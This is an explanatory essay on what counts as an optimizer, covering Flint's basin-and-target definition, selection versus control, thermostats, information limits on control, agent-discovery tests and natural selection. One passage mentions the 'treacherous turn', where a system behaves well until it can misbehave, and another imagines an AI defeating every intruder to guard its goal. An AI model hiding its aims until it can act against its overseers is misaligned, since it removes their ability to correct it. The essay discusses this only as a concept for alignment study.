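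In the much richer case of the tree, Flint imagines a sealed region 100 meters on each side, with soil, air and one tree. Almost every possible arrangement of the region's atoms is a haze of gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. From any of these few, whether the tree is a seed or half grown, the region tends toward an even smaller set in which the tree is fully grown. Someone can strip leaves, cut branches, move soil or even fell the tree at the base, after which Flint says it will sprout a new trunk. The final pattern of branches will differ, but the tree will still grow as large as it can.

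Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that gets optimized. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow. DNA is a better candidate for the engine, because a copying error in it can disable a tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few makes little difference, and the DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. A tree is also hard to retarget, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

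The sealed tree will eventually run out of energy, die and decay. The same is true of every system in a sealed chamber, so strictly speaking none of them stays at its target. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether a system approaches its target by some time T. *Defining optimization* likewise treats optimization as something a system can do for a while and then stop doing.

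### The cap again, and a question that Flint declines

Flint excludes the bottle cap because its target is no smaller than its basin. Water that starts inside the bottle stays there, but if someone moves a drop outside, nothing brings it back. So the only starting states that lead to "all the water is inside" are the ones where it is already inside. Flint compares this to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but isn't moving toward anything.

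This is a better reason for excluding the cap than the intuition that caps don't optimize, but it applies only to that target. If someone shakes the capped bottle and stands it on a table, the water runs down the sides and collects at the bottom. With "water at the bottom" as the target, the bottle is a weak optimizing system, like the ball in the valley. In both cases, gravity moves the system toward the target.

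A commenter raised evaporation as a problem. Without rain, an upturned cap with a little water in it tends to end up dry, however much water it held. Flint replied that Filan's example was about a cap on a bottle. He accepted a related case, a container that evaporates any water poured into it and condenses it in the middle. He said this container would be an optimizing system, like the ball, and that neither it nor the ball has anything resembling agency.

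Another commenter imagined a more awkward case for the rule that excluded the cap. A very capable AI has the single goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and it stops caring once anyone has disturbed the pieces. Like the cap, it has a target no smaller than its basin, yet it might outwit every burglar who came near the board. A defender of the definition can include the burglars in the system. The AI then keeps turning states with a burglar at the door into states without one, so its basin is larger than its target. That seems a fair answer, but it means that someone who draws the system too narrowly can miss a powerful optimizer.

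Flint treats the liver differently. He agrees that a person working to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to making money. The person needs a liver to do this, but Flint argues that we can't sensibly ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes, any more than we can ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer here and asking only about the whole system.

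Filan replied that the liver clearly does optimize, since it keeps conditions in the body steady. His question had been whether it optimizes his income, and he still thought it didn't. This reply fits Flint's definition fairly well, because we can treat the liver and blood as the system and healthy blood chemistry as the target, then test whether the chemistry recovers after a disturbance.

Declining the question also doesn't help a programmer who has a trained network and wants to know whether that network is an optimizer. Dovetail's page *Optimizer* proposes a way to find the part of a system responsible for optimization. If two states of the system differ only in one region, and one state leads to optimization while the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the region is an optimizer. The robot passes this test, since the valley loses most of its robustness when the robot is broken.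 But the liver passes too, since a person with a working liver goes on making money and a person with a failed one doesn't. The test therefore counts the liver as an optimizer, which is what Filan objected to in the first place.

The page leaves open whether its test is sufficient, and adds a second consideration, which is how much of a part's surroundings we could change before it stopped producing the result. The robot could get balls to the bottom of many valleys, whereas a liver contributes to a bank balance only in the body of someone with a job. This is closer to what the programmer wants to know, because a network is more worrying if it keeps pursuing its target in unfamiliar surroundings.

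### How much smaller, and how many steps

Flint requires the target to be smaller than the basin but doesn't say by how much. If the basin has a million states and the target has all but one of them, the system meets the requirement, but we learn almost nothing from knowing that it does. A natural fix is to take the ratio of the basin's size to the target's and express it in bits, in the style of Yudkowsky. If a valley has 1,000 places for a ball and one of them is the bottom, the ratio gives log2(1,000), or about 10 bits.

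Another commenter pointed out that the ratio depends on how we describe the system. Suppose someone bolts ten switches to a post in the valley, and each springs back to "off" when released. Every switch doubles the number of starting states, so the basin becomes 1,024 times larger while the target stays the same size. The score rises to about 20 bits, though the ball rolls as before. To prevent this, we would need a rule about which features to count, and people with different interests might reasonably choose different features.

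Some goals also lack a target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible is never finished, and Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit. A critical review that accompanies *The ground of optimization* recommends scoring states on a continuous scale instead of dividing them into target and non-target states. This is closer to an ordinary objective function, and it can represent the driver's goal.

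A different objection concerns programs that don't approach an answer gradually, such as one a commenter described that minimizes a function by algebra alone. For Flint's score, such a program would set the slope 4x(x² − 2) to zero and solve for x, which gives 0, √2 and −√2. Their scores are 4, 0 and 0, so it discards the first and prints √2. Anyone would call this solving an optimization problem, but the program has no current guess, so no one can change the guess and watch the program correct it.

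One reply is that the computer is a physical system too. It starts in one of many states and ends in one with √2 in its output, so perhaps it also has a basin. But this reply is too broad, because a program that just prints 1.41421356, a number somebody typed into it, also takes the computer from many starting states to the same output.

We can even make the stored answer more robust than the search. A loop that sets x to 1.41421356 on every pass recovers in one step if someone overwrites x with 0.5, whereas gradient descent needed seven steps to get close. The loop also recovers from −1, 0 and 3, and gradient descent did not. Judged by how well x withstands interference, the loop is the better optimizing system, although it doesn't calculate anything.

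Flint didn't design his definition to detect search, so this isn't a mistake in it. But it limits what a robustness test can show about a trained network. If a network keeps returning to the right answer after a disturbance, it might be searching for that answer, or training might have stored it. To tell these apart, we would have to change the problem as well as the guess. For example, the algebraic program can solve for √3 if we give it a new function, while the loop will keep setting x to the old number.

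### Accepting a dull kind of optimization

The review argues that Flint's clause about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it from reaching the target, because every state in the basin leads there. Without the clause, Flint's definition describes a system with an *attractor*, a standard idea in dynamical systems theory, and Flint acknowledges the connection. The ball meets this definition because it has an attractor, as do many other simple things.

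Dovetail's *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers, though it admits that people are interested in optimization because it seems unusual or impressive, and that very simple systems with attractors are neither. It says agents are the more interesting class. Another Dovetail page adds that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about the change. Altair says in *About this wiki* that he was writing all of the group's pages himself and that his colleagues will have their own beliefs.

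Counting the ball's roll as optimization keeps the definition simple but leaves open what "trying" adds. The reviewer suggests that it adds learning. A ball ends up at the bottom of one valley, whereas an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer worries that speaking only of optimization will lump AI risks together with pandemics and runaway global warming, which also spread or settle into states we don't want but need quite different remedies.

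Yudkowsky also separates the ball from more impressive optimizers by how we predict them. In his May 2026 wording of LessWrong's reference page on optimization, he describes optimization as a viewpoint we take on a process when supposing it has a target makes the outcome easier to predict. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who plays against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be confident of losing but can't say where Stockfish will move next. They can predict the end of the game better by assuming Stockfish is playing to win than by trying to follow its calculations.

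To predict where a ball on a rugged mountain will stop, we do best to follow it down, letting it roll in the steepest direction from wherever it is and allowing for its momentum, until it drops into a pit. If we assumed that it was heading for the foot of the mountain, we would wrongly expect it to steer around the pits. With Stockfish, assuming that it is heading for a win works better than following its calculations step by step, so Stockfish is more of an optimizer than the ball.

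The comparison depends on the mountain being rugged. In a smooth bowl, "it will end up at the bottom" predicts the ball very well, but we can also easily predict its path from the slope, so knowing the goal adds little. Flint and Yudkowsky would agree that the robot optimizes more than the ball, Flint because the robot can get past more obstacles, and Yudkowsky because we can use its goal to predict where the ball will end up when the slope alone would mislead us.

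Filan's 2018 objection, that such tests fail once someone can compute a program's behavior from its source code, applies here too. Yudkowsky later wrote that Stockfish still counts as more of an optimizer even if we could in principle know it in more detail than the ball, which partly answers the objection. Someone with the complete code still can't run it in their head, so "it will win" remains a very good shortcut. With a second computer, though, they could work out each move exactly, and the goal would no longer be the only practical way to predict what Stockfish does.

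The shortcut also depends on knowing the goal, since the prediction is based on it. We know that Stockfish plays to win because people built it to do that. Filan's programmer has a controller that may have picked up an unknown goal in training, and wants to find out before running it. The programmer could propose goals and test them against the controller's behavior, but that would mean running the controller before checking it.

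### A wall across the valley

Most people expect that anything being optimized has an optimizer, probably one with an intention. The tree is a problem for the first expectation, and the ball is a problem for both. A learner who calls the tree an optimizing system but not the ball should try to explain why. The reason can't be that the ball is only obeying physics, because the tree is too.

A mentor can then put the wall back across the slope and ask what is the least we could add to the ball to get it past. A motor that always drives downhill would push against the wall. The ball would need to detect the wall and move away from the bottom, or at least sideways, before continuing down. The mentor can ask whether that requires comparing different routes. A fixed rule, such as "if you hit something, turn left", would get the ball around some walls without any comparison. A learner who notices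 this has found a class of devices between the ball and the robot.

The robot is more than a very robust ball. Someone can change a few bits, and the robot will work just as hard to get the ball to the top. Flint's scale makes this difference easy to miss because it puts the robot and the ball on one line. A ball in a deep, steep pit will reach the bottom more dependably than a clumsy robot could carry it there, but digging the pit deeper doesn't make the ball more like an agent.

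## The thermostat: feedback without search

Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature the room settles at, much as altering a few bits changes where Flint's robot carries the ball. The thermostat is far simpler than the robot. A *sensor* responds to the air temperature, and the dial holds a *set point*, the temperature somebody has chosen. The thermostat compares the two and switches a heater on or off.

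In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a simple thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set point, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. If the dial is at 20°C and the room is at 17°C, the heater comes on and runs until the room reaches 21. The room then cools to 19, and the heater comes on again. If someone opens a window, the room cools to 19 sooner, so the heater comes on sooner.

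Engineers call this *negative feedback*. The sensor measures the heater's effect on the room temperature, and the thermostat acts to reduce any difference between that temperature and the set temperature. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning has no feedback, so it would heat the house even on a hot day.

The thermostat satisfies the counterfactual definition, because the room stays much closer to 20 degrees with it than without it. The thermostat, heater and room together also satisfy Flint's definition, because the room returns to a narrow range of temperatures from a wide range of starting temperatures, even after a disturbance. But the thermostat doesn't satisfy the internal-search definition. It represents its target and compares the room's temperature with it, but it doesn't compare possible courses of action.

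A learner may object that the thermostat chooses between "on" and "off". A thermostat that did choose might forecast the room's temperature ten minutes ahead for each option. With a set point of 20°C and the room at 19.5°C, it predicts 20.5°C with the heater on and 19.1°C with it off, so it turns the heater on because 20.5°C is closer to the set point. This device searches, though only over two options. It would keep the room about as warm as the ordinary thermostat does, but only the forecasting thermostat is an optimizer by the internal-search definition.

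### Purpose as feedback

The idea that feedback is enough for purpose is older than AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept. Many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to need a future result to cause present behavior. Feedback avoids this problem, because a torpedo that homes in on a ship turns left in response to the error in its current course, not the explosion to come. The three contrasted the torpedo with a gun, which people use for a purpose but which has no purpose built into how it works. A bottle cap is like the gun in this respect.

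The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people can pursue things that don't exist. A man may grope in the dark for matches when there are none in the room, so no signal from the matches can be guiding his hand.

A thermostat can also have a target that isn't there. If someone sets the dial to 30 and the heater can only warm the room to 25, the thermostat will call for heat indefinitely. The feedback comes from the room, not from the target temperature. This answers Taylor's objection for the thermostat, but only because the dial setting represents a temperature the room never reaches. Something in the man must likewise represent the matches, or we couldn't say that he was looking for matches rather than a candle. The reply therefore relies on internal states, whereas Rosenblueth and his colleagues had hoped to define purpose by behavior.

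### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy said that a thermostat has beliefs as well as a purpose. He gave it three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

McCarthy admits that this was partly a provocation, and that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. He holds that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His conditions include that the beliefs come from observation, that they lead to actions that serve the goal, and that we ascribe only as many as we need to account for the behavior. A stone gets none, since it does nothing that needs explaining. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy,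 1983), a draft magazine article, compares the thermostat to the number one and the stone to zero. Nobody would invent numbers just to count single objects, but a theory of numbers should include one.

The best evidence for his position comes from a fault in his own heating. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The fault turned out to be a stuck valve instead, but thinking in terms of beliefs had given him two sensible things to check. This way of thinking also applies to thermostats in general, however they measure temperature.

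However, knowing which of the three beliefs the thermostat has, and its goal, isn't always enough to tell whether the heater is on. At 20°C the thermostat "believes" that the room is OK, but the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too hot.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim. He argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. Filan's argument about the bottle cap has the same form, and someone who already shares McCarthy's view of belief can answer Searle in the same way, by accepting the odd result.

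Daniel Dennett's position is easier to reconcile with both. As McCarthy summarizes it, we can understand a system by its physical parts, by what somebody designed it to do, or by ascribing beliefs and goals to it (the intentional stance). The design is usually enough for an alarm clock. We can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits, though a repairer needs to know.

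In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett grants that a plain thermostat's beliefs are hardly about rooms. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As we add more ways of detecting cold and responding to it, the device fits fewer surroundings, and it becomes more natural to say that it represents a room. Dennett denies that real belief begins at any particular moment in this process.

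The thermostat is useful for thinking about optimizers because it shows that a system can have a goal without doing any search. McCarthy attributes beliefs and a goal to the thermostat but, as he notes, no reasoning. Even if Searle is right that these are not real beliefs, the dial still sets a target temperature and the room still ends up near it.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A *selection process* tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. The main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result. The algorithm can try any option, an option's score doesn't depend on what was tried before, and only the final answer matters.

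A *control process* acts along a single path and steers as it goes. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which makes one flight. It gets partial feedback on the way, but the full result comes too late to act on. Each turn affects both the outcome and which turns are still possible. The woman who compared three routes to work was selecting, but once she is on the road she is controlling, because she can't try the same junction three ways and keep the best.

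We can measure a selection process fairly objectively by comparing its output with an option drawn at random. A controller follows only one path, so we have to imagine the others and decide what would count as no control. We may also have to guess the goal. This is why the bottle cap's score in bits depended so much on the comparison we chose, as a thermostat's would.

Hubinger and colleagues restricted their definition to selection. Demski doesn't call this a mistake, but points out that it excludes things much more powerful than bottle caps, such as plants. He suggests that a harmful system with no search inside would be less likely to plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to misbehave. A system without search could still do great damage. He adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident about this.

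Demski also thinks that people judge algorithms by the wrong standard when they confuse selection with control. A selection process can produce terrible results for a million steps as long as the last result is good, while a controller has to perform acceptably throughout. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, began as a way for a system to learn while acting. Researchers now often use it to produce a finished system, which made Demski less surprised when cruder search methods beat it on some problems.

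Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a game by searching through imagined games, where it can take back moves that would be final in the real one. Its search can be no better than its model of the game, and Demski compares confusing selection and control with confusing a map and the territory. An engineer who tests ten thermostat designs and manufactures the best has used selection to make a controller. Even a search involves some control, because each test takes time and the choice of what to test next matters.

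Demski tries several ways to draw a precise line between selection and control and finds a problem with each. One is that selection has perfect feedback and control doesn't. But neural networks are usually trained with noisy feedback, which Demski still counts as selection, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another is that in selection, earlier choices don't affect later ones. But a gambler at a row of slot machines with fixed odds faces the same choices every time, and Demski considers this a control problem because every pull wins or loses real money.

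Demski prefers the idea that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this definition well, since it is plainly selection but has to work with organisms that live and die as it proceeds. He then considers whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. We could look at how well a controller does in the world, or we could look inside it for beliefs and goals and imagine them if there are none, as McCarthy did with the thermostat. He ends by saying he is probably still somewhat confused.

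His doubts don't affect the thermostat much, because it counts as control under every distinction he draws. They matter more for anyone who wants to claim, as a technical finding, that an unfamiliar system "only controls".

### What a sensor is worth

Demski thought somebody might invent a measure of control that gave bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one, whether or not they searched. A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) does part of this. It concerns how much a controller can gain by observing a system before acting on it.

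They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its *entropy*, H = −Σ p log2 p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. A state we know for certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. A controller that makes the final state more predictable reduces entropy. They proved that

entropy reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information the controller has about the state

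The information term is the *mutual information* between the controller's action and the starting state, which is how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other.

In a version of Touchette and Lloyd's example, a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, so its entropy is 1 bit, and somebody wants it hot. The controller can only leave the room as it is or flip it, turning hot to cold and cold to hot. Without a sensor, the controller might always flip, never flip or flip at random, but the room would still be hot half the time, so the controller removes 0 bits of entropy. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the room only when it is cold, so the room always ends up hot and the controller removes 1 bit.

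If the sensor is right 90% of the time, the room ends up hot 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. The sensor's information about the room is also 0.53 bits, so the controller removes as much entropy as the theorem allows.

| Sensor | Information | Room afterwards | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | hot half the time | 0 bits |
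| Right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | hot 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Always right | 1 bit | always hot | 1 bit |
| Always wrong | 1 bit | always cold | 1 bit |

In the last row, the sensor always reports the opposite of the truth, so the controller flips the room whenever it is hot and leaves it whenever it is cold. The room always ends up cold, which is perfectly predictable. Because entropy measures only predictability, the controller gets the highest possible score for a result nobody wanted.

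*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2001) explains the main step of the proof, which is to sort the occasions by what the controller does. On the occasions when it flips the room, it acts just like a sensorless controller that always flips, so it can't remove more entropy from them than the best sensorless controller could. The same is true of the occasions when it leaves the room alone. Any further reduction must come from the sorting, which reduces entropy by exactly the amount of information the controller has.

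### Comparing the thermostat with the cap

A bottle cap does the same thing whether or not the water is in the bottle, so it has 0 bits of information about the water and works without feedback. Touchette and Lloyd give a throttle and a hand brake as examples of the same kind of control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a December 2025 post that explains the theorem to alignment researchers, contrasts earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs muffle whatever sound arrives, while the headphones measure the sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it, so what they do depends on what they detect, as with a thermostat.

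The information term therefore separates the cap from the thermostat, as Demski hoped. Entropy reduction does this much less well. A cap that fails on 1 trip in 100 leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the water is still in the bottle. An open bottle that keeps its water on 1 trip in 1,000 leaves only 0.01 bits, because we can be almost sure the water will spill.

Controlling a room's temperature well does not by itself show that a thermostat has information about the room. If the weather is steady and someone leaves a heater on at a fixed power, the room will warm or cool until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. It ends up at the same temperature wherever it started, without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller needs no information if it can use actions like this, which they call dissipative. The inference from good control to information does work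 for the room with two states, because neither action there can make different starting states end up the same.

A thermostat is useful because the weather changes, and a heater with a fixed output would leave the room at a different temperature each day. But the theorem's baseline is the most uncertainty that a controller without a sensor could remove from *any* distribution of starting states, including the easy case where the weather is steady and only the room's temperature is uncertain. A real thermostat may never beat that baseline, in which case the theorem implies nothing about how much information it uses. We know that it uses its sensor because warming the sensor turns the heater off.

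The baseline also explains a result that seems to contradict the theorem. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on theories of agency, asked how many bits of optimization a controller could gain from one bit of observation. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, answered "arbitrarily many". Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 temperatures, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and its control panel has two buttons. One button brings the room to 20°C from any temperature, the other does nothing, and a coin toss decides each day which is which. Always pressing the left button removes 5 bits on average, while looking at the coin before choosing a button removes all 10, so one bit of observation adds 5 bits of optimization.

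The gain would have been larger with more possible temperatures. The theorem still holds because its baseline includes the case where the result of the coin toss is already known, and a person could then remove all 10 bits without looking.

Information is not enough for control either. The December 2025 post describes a game in which a computer picks a string of five binary digits and a player tries to match it. A match turns the string into five zeros; otherwise the string stays the same. A player who sees none of the digits can reduce the final entropy to 4.94 bits, and one who sees two of them can reduce it only to 4.63. A player who sees all five but enters the opposite of each has the maximum information but doesn't reduce the entropy at all.

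A thermostat can use information about a room without having a model of it. People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" for the claim that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it, but in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth explains that they proved less than this. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness is equivalent to one that first calculates the system's state and then acts on it, but it doesn't have to calculate the state. For example, a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms and so breaks a circuit acts as if it had calculated the temperature, even though it hasn't.

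### When the heater cools

Suppose an electrician miswires a thermostat so that its signal for heat starts an air conditioner. When the room falls to 19°C, the thermostat sends the signal and the room gets colder. The thermostat keeps sending the signal, so the room cools until it is as cold as the air conditioner can make it. A person operating the same switch would notice the problem within minutes and try turning the switch off.

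In the two-state room, this mistake swaps "flip" and "leave". A controller with a perfect sensor then makes the room cold every time but still removes 1 bit, so the fault doesn't show up in Touchette and Lloyd's measure. It does show up in the behavior McCarthy wanted from a better heating system. His own couldn't detect a stuck valve, but he wrote that a more advanced one would know whether its actions had succeeded, report any failures and adapt to them.

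Zachary Kenton and colleagues made this kind of adaptation the mark of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test this, they draw a causal graph with an extra node for the rule each part follows, then change one rule, such as the heater's, and see whether another rule changes in response. The cooling heater is one of their examples. A thermostat already on the wall doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

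This answer makes the verdict depend on how much history we include. It also doesn't match the internal-search definition. After the electrician's visit, the forecasting thermostat would still search, but its forecasts would be wrong, so it would freeze the room and fail the test, just as the ordinary one would. An ordinary thermostat with the added rule "if ten minutes of heating have made the room colder, swap on and off" would recover from the mistake and pass the test without forecasting anything or comparing options.

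A defender of Kenton's definition can reply that the second device adapts only to the one change its designer expected. If the electrician had connected the signal to the garage lights, the swapping rule would be useless, whereas a person would go and find the fault. Two of Kenton's co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, later gave some mathematical support to the idea that wide adaptability takes something more like understanding than a special rule. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it.

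*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, again including Everitt, replaced the yes-or-no question with a score for how goal-directed a system is. The score depends on how much better we can predict the system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A working thermostat should score well, since "it keeps the room near 20" predicts most of its switching. It could therefore be quite goal-directed by the 2024 measure without being an agent under the 2022 definition.

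### Does the room regulate the thermostat?

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can learn as much about the temperature from the switch's position as we can about the switch's position from the temperature. Each also affects the other. A learner may therefore ask why we say that the thermostat regulates the room and not that the room regulates the thermostat.

We can tell whether the switch regulates the room's temperature or the room regulates the switch by considering a change in the weather. Suppose it is 10°C outside and the heater runs for 15 minutes in every hour to keep the room near 20°C. If the temperature outside falls to 0°C, the room loses heat about twice as fast, so the heater has to run for about 30 minutes in every hour, but the room's temperature hardly changes. If the room were regulating the switch, we would expect the switching to stay nearly the same and the temperature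 to change.

The dial supports the same conclusion. If someone turns it from 20 to 23, the room warms to about 23, but if someone warms the room to 23 with a wood stove, the dial stays at 20.

Strictly, though, the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own sensor, which matches the room's only if the sensor is in a sensible place. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. The thermostat also can't regulate anything without the heater and the room. "The thermostat regulates the room" is still a reasonable description of the whole loop, because the dial is the part of the loop that sets where the temperature ends up.

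### A very small person in the box

A thermostat has a goal that anyone can read off the dial, but nothing in the device works out how to reach it. The engineer did that, and built the thermostat so that its one response would usually be the right one. This makes it a puzzling case, because we tend to assume that anything with a goal must have some idea of how to reach it.

A mentor can ask the learner to imagine a box on the wall that contains either a thermostat or a very small person with a hand on the switch, and then ask how to tell which it is without opening the box. Most learners who have followed the story of the electrician will suggest making the heater cool the room instead of warming it. The mentor can then add that the person has strict orders to switch on below 19 degrees and off above 21. This person will leave the switch on, as a thermostat would, and shiver in the icy room.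 The learner has to decide whether the person is optimizing the room's temperature, given that they are able to but are only following a rule at the moment.

A system without search can be more harmful than a thermostat. If a thermostat's sensor slips behind a cold pipe, the thermostat will run the heater all night and make the house as hot as the heater can. It does this without planning, and a search might even have helped prevent it. The damage is small because the heater has limited power.

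## Evolution: selection without a mind

An engineer worked out the thermostat's rule before the device was used. Animals also have mechanisms that keep their bodies at a steady temperature, but natural selection produced them without a forecast, a plan or anything like a dial that holds the target.

Suppose someone mows a lawn every week. Most of the dandelions have tall stems, and the mower usually cuts off their heads before they can seed. One dandelion in ten has a stem so short that the blade passes over it. The plants differ in height (*variation*), seedlings tend to resemble their parents (*inheritance*), and short plants leave more seedlings than tall ones (*differential reproduction*). If a short plant leaves three surviving seedlings for every one that a tall plant leaves, the share of short plants rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90% over the next four generations.

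Nobody chose short dandelions, and the owner of the lawn would rather have none. Selection has no foresight either. If the owner sells the mower next spring, tall plants will then do better, but that doesn't help them this year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, Darwin's theory explains how living things became so well adapted without a designer, but the explanation depends on what "fitness" means. On the lawn, it can mean the number of surviving seedlings a plant leaves.

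### A search with no stored objective

In natural selection, many variants arise, each gets feedback in the form of offspring, and the successful ones become more common. This is clearly a search, and Demski counts it as a selection process. But the internal-search definition also requires an objective function that the system explicitly represents, and nothing on the lawn represents the number of seedlings. Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote the definition, still treat evolution as an optimizer. They write that, to a first approximation, it selects organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives.

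The LessWrong post *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that evolution doesn't meet the definition because it has no stored objective and we can't point to a separate thing that does the optimizing. The direction of selection also changes with the population. In side-blotched lizards, for example, the most common throat color changes in a repeating cycle. If every step raised some fixed score, a population that returned to its starting point would score higher than before, which is impossible because it is the same population.

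A commenter answered the point about the stored objective with one line of code. The line multiplies y by 1.5 − xy²/2, and when it is run repeatedly from a reasonable first guess, y settles at 1/√x. With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.3, the next values are 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.500. This is a standard way of optimizing y, but the line never calculates how far y is from the answer. Likewise, the rule for finding the square root of two by hand uses the slope of the score but never the score itself. If natural selection isn't an optimizer because it has no stored objective, these programs aren't optimizers either.

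The commenter answered the point about cycles with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so the best way to play keeps changing, and a similar program for another game might cycle through the same strategies. Yet AlphaZero's training is plainly optimization. The post's author said that this example had made them substantially less confident in their argument. They still saw one difference, because AlphaZero's code contains the conditions for checkmate, which a programmer could find and change.

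The commenter also guessed that Hubinger and colleagues required an explicit objective in order to rule out invented scores, such as one that a bottle cap maximizes by behaving like a bottle cap. A looser requirement would be that we can work out the objective fairly directly from how the process operates, without having to run it and look at the result.

Natural selection partly meets this looser requirement. We can see from how it works that variants leaving more offspring become more common. This tells us how to compare variants that live side by side, but it doesn't give us a score for whole populations, which is what people often have in mind when they say evolution maximizes fitness.

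### A population that gets steadily worse

Suppose that the animals in a population meet in pairs, and that an animal's number of offspring depends on how the two behave. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator has 0 and the defector has 5. Two defectors have 1 each. Offspring behave as their parent did. If x is the share of cooperators and the animals meet at random, then

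cooperator's fitness = 3x

defector's fitness = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

mean fitness = 1 + 3x − x²

To find the share of cooperators in the next generation, we multiply x by the cooperators' fitness and divide by the mean fitness. Biologists call this kind of model *replicator dynamics*. If the population starts with 90% cooperators, the model gives these results.

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
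|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

A defector always does better than a cooperator in the same generation, so selection favors defectors at every step. But the more defectors there are, the worse everyone does. Mean fitness falls from 2.89 toward 1, the lowest value it can have in this population. Selection alone causes this decline, without any accident, harmful mutation or change in the weather.

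On the lawn, by contrast, mean fitness rises from 1.2 to 2.8 seedlings per plant over the four generations. The difference is that a short dandelion has the same advantage however many other short dandelions there are. Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when an animal's fitness depends on how common its type is. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection in such cases maximizes even a quantity closely related to fitness.

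The share of defectors rises in every generation, so we could say that the process maximizes it, but we would then be inferring the objective from the result.

Flint's definition works better for this population. Any mixture that includes some defectors moves toward all defectors, and if someone adds cooperators, the population returns to that state. So the population is an optimizing system, although its target is the worst possible state for the average animal.

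### What Fisher's theorem promises

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in mean fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness varies because of genes. Mean fitness can fall, as the cooperators and defectors show, even though the theorem seems to imply that it can't, since a variance is never negative. Fisher knew about such cases and later constructed one himself.

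George Price proposed in 1972 that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. We hold each type's fitness at its old value and count only the effect of the new shares. In a model with separate generations, the theorem then says

partial change in mean fitness = genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

For organisms that reproduce sexually, the variance includes only the *additive* part, which comes from the average effect of each gene.

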